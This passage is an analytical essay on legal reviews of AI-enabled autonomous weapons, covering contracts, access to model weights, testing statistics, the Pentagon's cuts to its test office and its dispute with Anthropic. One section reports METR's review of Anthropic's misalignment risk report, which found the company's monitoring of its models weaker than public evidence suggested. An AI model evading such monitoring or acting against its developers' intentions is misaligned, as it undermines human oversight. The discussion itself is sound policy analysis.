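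Australia's military hosted two expert meetings in Sydney on reviewing autonomous weapons. *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Articles of War, 2024) reports that participants at the first, in March 2023, asked what contextual information a reviewer needs, since assessing an autonomous function may require a broader analysis than usual. The second meeting, in April 2024, covered the role of industry, the security of the weapons and information sharing. *Weapons*, a 2024 post on the law blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the introduction to that meeting's report.

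Contracts are often the first obstacle to getting evidence. An army may buy the right to use a classifier without the right to inspect it. If it buys a subscription, the model may stay on the vendor's computers and change whenever the vendor updates it, so the reviewer has no fixed version to examine. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urges states to acknowledge that how companies license and contract for these systems creates new transparency and accountability problems.

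Companies also have good commercial reasons to guard a model's weights. A file of five million weights is small enough to email, and a rival who obtained it would have much of what the company spent years developing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI, notes that companies typically limit and control auditors' access for this reason.

Fear of liability is harder to deal with. A list of the munition's known failures would help the reviewer, but it might help the families of people it kills sue the company, so the company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. A state could agree to take on the liability, though the company would then have less reason to look for faults.

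Security classification can keep information from both the reviewer and the company's engineers. The reviewer may not be allowed to see test pictures that another government has classified, and the engineers may not be allowed to see the war plans. If the engineers don't know that the army expects to fight over farmland, they will have no reason to photograph tractors.

### The access each method needs

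A reviewer doesn't need every secret to learn something useful. Many of the most valuable checks require only the ability to run the model.

| Evidence | Running the model | Weights | Training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates from trials | Needed, thousands of times | Not needed | Useful for checking that the test pictures are new |
| Search for decoys that work | Needed | Makes the search faster | Not needed |
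| Heat maps made by covering parts of a picture | Needed, with scores as well as labels | Not needed | Not needed |
| Probes and studies of neurons | Needed | Needed | Useful as a source of pictures |
| Formal proof | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Fingerprint of the delivered version | Not needed | Needed by whoever computes it | Not needed |
| Missing types of vehicle | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
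| Tracing a mistake to training pictures | Needed | Needed, from several points in training | Needed |

The manufacturer could let a government laboratory run the classifier by supplying a sealed computer that accepts pictures and returns scores. At ten pictures a second, it would score 30,000 in 50 minutes. For checks that need the weights, the reviewer's engineers could work in a locked room at the company, run their own programs and take away only the results. They could also inspect the training pictures there, as long as they drew the sample themselves.

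The army should write these rights into the contract, because the company has little reason to grant them after the sale. But lawyers often arrive too late to ask for them. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) observe in *A method for ethical AI in Defence* that Article 36 reviews typically happen late in acquisition. They propose a structured dialogue between the military and its suppliers during design.

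### Why importing states are worst placed

A state that buys a finished weapon from abroad must still conduct its own review, as Lawand explains in the ICRC guide, but it is in the weakest position to obtain the evidence. It had no say in the training images or the trials. The exporting government may have classified the results, and its export rules may require a licence before the company can share technical data. A small buyer also has little bargaining power, and its terrain may look nothing like the exporter's test range.

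Such a state might buy 200 loitering munitions and get no direct access to the classifier. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would need 3,000 failure-free passes over different civilian vehicles. At 20 vehicles per flight, that takes 150 flights, which would use up three-quarters of the munitions if they can't land and fly again. With the sealed computer, the state could photograph its own traffic from an ordinary commercial drone and test the classifier on those images without losing any munitions.

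Few states seem equipped to do either. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that more than 100 states had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year, far more than the handful known to review them. The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2023) supported legal reviews of autonomous weapons but warned that the reviews would take considerable human and financial resources.

Cost is also a reason for states to cooperate, as Boulanin argued in 2015 in SIPRI's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews*. The savings could be large. If five states each fly 600 failure-free passes with the same version of a system, each state's results support only a failure rate below 0.5 per cent, while the pooled 3,000 passes support one below 0.1 per cent. The pooled figure describes the average of the five countries' conditions, so a state with unusual terrain would gain less. The states would also have to report their failures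 honestly, because if one left out a single wrong attack, the correct limit would be about 0.16 per cent.

### Who can read the evidence

Access to evidence is of little use to reviewers who can't interpret it. Buchan argues that reviewers need not be technology experts but must understand the weapon well enough to review it effectively. Boulanin and Verbruggen go further and want reviewers to have a good grasp of computer science, robotics, biotechnology and neuroscience. Hardly any lawyers have that knowledge, so in practice reviewers depend on specialists.

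How much reviewers depend on technical specialists varies with the evidence. After a few days' training, a lawyer could check whether a test report gives the false-positive rate, the number of independent trials and the version tested. Judging a study of a classifier's neurons takes a specialist, and many of these specialists work for AI companies. A ministry that wants an independent opinion has to find someone with the right skills, a security clearance and no stake in the sale.

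The developer's own tests are worth using because they may be the largest anyone has run, and a reviewer can check them by rerunning a random sample. Suppose a developer reports 50 errors on 10,000 pictures of civilian vehicles. If a government laboratory reruns 300 of those pictures and every result matches the report, then by the 3/*n* rule the developer has misreported no more than about 1 per cent of the results, or 100 pictures. The true number of errors could be as high as 150, an error rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 0.5. Rerunning the sample can expose false reporting, but it cannot show whether the developer chose easy pictures, so the laboratory still needs some pictures of its own.

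The United States has had an office to provide this kind of scrutiny since 1983, when Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee realistic weapons testing independently of the officials who run the programmes. The office issued the Pentagon's December 2024 manual on testing AI. Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, and to end its contractor support. It had previously had 94 staff, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* (June 2025). In his memo, Hegseth described some of the office's functions as redundant and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

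The order left in place the duties Congress had given the office, so the office entered 2026 with the same duties and about half the people. The armed services run most of the trials, and the office approves their plans and assesses the results. The staff cuts are therefore most likely to weaken its checks. For example, it may not notice that a service has flown past the same 30 lorries 100 times each. Hegseth may be right that some of the old work was duplication. But AI adds to the office's workload, since each retrained model may need new trials, and people who understand both neural networks and weapons testing are hard to replace.

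### What an outside reviewer found at Anthropic

Civilian AI offers a rare public example of what independent access can change. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by acting against their developers' intentions. The evaluation group METR examined that claim in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report.

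METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view.

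METR also agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which may not last. It gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. Similarly, a munition with a poor classifier may be acceptable because the army flies it only over empty desert. If the weapons reviewer records only that the risk is low, a later commander may assume that the classifier is good and use the munition near a village.

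One review of one company is weak evidence about outside reviews in general, and METR assessed general-purpose models, not a weapon. Anthropic was also willing to show METR material it had kept from the public. An arms manufacturer has less reason to share such material unless the contract requires it.

### Faster buying and faster updates

Hegseth set out the Pentagon's current approach in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (January 2026). He tells officials in the memo to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy aims to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

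American weapons reviews rest on departmental policy, so that waiver power could, on its face, apply to them. This doesn't mean anyone has waived a review, and no waiver could release the United States from the laws of war. The more immediate risk is that reviews go ahead with less evidence. If a drone made 100 test passes a day, the trials needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take all 30 days and leave the lawyer no time to read the results. The 30-day goal concerns general-purpose models, which testers can run much faster than a drone, but a trial of how well analysts catch such a model's mistakes can go only as fast as the analysts work.

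There is a serious argument for speed. Soldiers and civilians may die while an army under attack waits for a better weapon, and a classifier that can't recognise the enemy's newest decoy may be more dangerous than a hastily tested update. In Ukraine, units near the front modify drones to keep up with the enemy. The Lieber Institute post on reviews at the tactical edge finds that such rapid innovation strains US weapons review policy, and argues that the United States should consider changing that policy before it faces the same conditions.

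Workshops and front-line units also work outside the procedures that bring weapons to a ministry's lawyers. On 15 April 2026 the ICRC brought legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts together in Kyiv to discuss this problem, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from a Harvard Law School programme. Buchan accepts that a commander can conduct a review with a legal adviser's help, but doubts that they will have the technical knowledge, or access to the right experts, to review a weapon that uses AI. A ministry could let units change batteries, antennas and airframes on their own authority while keeping the classifier's weights locked. This would preserve much of the speed of local modification, but moving the camera could still affect the classifier's performance.

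### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January memo also directed officials to write "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. That conflicted with the terms set by Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February 2026. He wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which needed guardrails that did not yet exist. He didn't oppose the weapons in principle, and accepted that they might prove critical to national defence. According to the statement, Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

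Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded to the company's position the same day, saying that the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a private company dictating how it makes operational decisions, which Parnell argued could put military operations and troops at risk.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

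The Pentagon has a good argument about authority. The state is legally responsible for its weapons, and a vendor that can't see the war plans is badly placed to decide which uses are acceptable. But "any lawful use" doesn't specify which uses are lawful. For an autonomous weapon, legal reviewers have to determine that, and the answer depends partly on the reliability that Amodei was describing. The contract therefore makes the review more important while the department is trying to shorten the testing that reviewers rely on.

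A reviewer could treat Anthropic's refusal as a manufacturer's warning, like a label giving the temperature above which a fuse becomes unstable. The warning is more credible because companies seldom criticize their own products, although Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect. The reviewer should ask for the test results behind the warning. A company that gives up a contractual ban on some use should still have to tell the buyer why it wanted the ban.

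The lawsuit also raised the question of who controls updates. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might alter or disable its models during a military operation, which the company denied it could do. The practical answer for a reviewer is to require a copy with fixed weights on government-controlled computers and to check its digital fingerprint, because otherwise neither side can easily prove which version was running.

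### What states keep secret and what they share

States have good reasons to keep the details of a review confidential. An enemy that learned the classifier mistakes tanks under blue tarpaulins for lorries could cover its tanks with blue tarpaulins. The conditions of approval can also be useful to an opponent. If the army may not launch the munition within five kilometres of a public road, an enemy that knows this can protect its tanks by parking them beside one.

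Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a review was careful or a mere formality. Buchan writes that it can make reviews uneven in intensity and raise doubts about whether states conduct them at all. No international body inspects military AI the way inspectors check nuclear and chemical weapons, so Goussac and Liivoja see national reviews as the main way for states to demonstrate that they can use these systems lawfully. They argue that, for this purpose, a state can withhold its findings and the technical detail but should disclose how it conducts reviews, at what points in a system's life, and against which standards.

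For the munition, a ministry could publish the number of failure-free passes it requires, the rule for retesting a new version, and whether the people who run the trials answer to the programme manager. None of this would help an enemy design a decoy. The ministry might still hesitate, because readers could estimate from the required number of passes roughly how many wrong attacks it would tolerate. But that would be more a political embarrassment than a security risk, and the public has a fair claim to know the figure.

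Some governments have been comparing their review methods for years. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a 2015 forum in which fourteen states took part, with some sessions open to academics, procurement teams and arms companies. Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) includes an account of the Netherlands' experience with greater transparency. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that officials again presented their national practices at a third expert meeting, in Geneva in March 2025. In the September 2026 talks, Britain said the draft paragraph on legal reviews was particularly valuable for encouraging states to exchange practice voluntarily, according to the United Nations transcript.

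Progress towards common standards has been slow. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, who wrote the Articles of War post on state submissions, collated all of states' written submissions to the UN expert talks between 2013 and 2023 and found that states' positions on legal reviews had developed little. They drew 18 discussion points from the submissions for the first Sydney meeting, and the participants expanded these into 30 elements of possible good practice. Goussac, Liivoja, Sanders, Copeland and two other specialists have since been preparing a fuller guide, *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, which Goussac and Liivoja described in 2025 as forthcoming.

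Experts from only eight states attended the 2024 Sydney meeting: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of these countries are wealthy, and several had established review procedures long before the meeting. Turkey and Israel, which make autonomous weapons, were not on the list, and neither were Russia and China.

A small importing state would probably gain more from shared test material than from another list of principles. States could build a common library of labelled pictures of tractors, buses and ambulances from many countries without revealing their war plans, though they would have to keep part of it secret from manufacturers.
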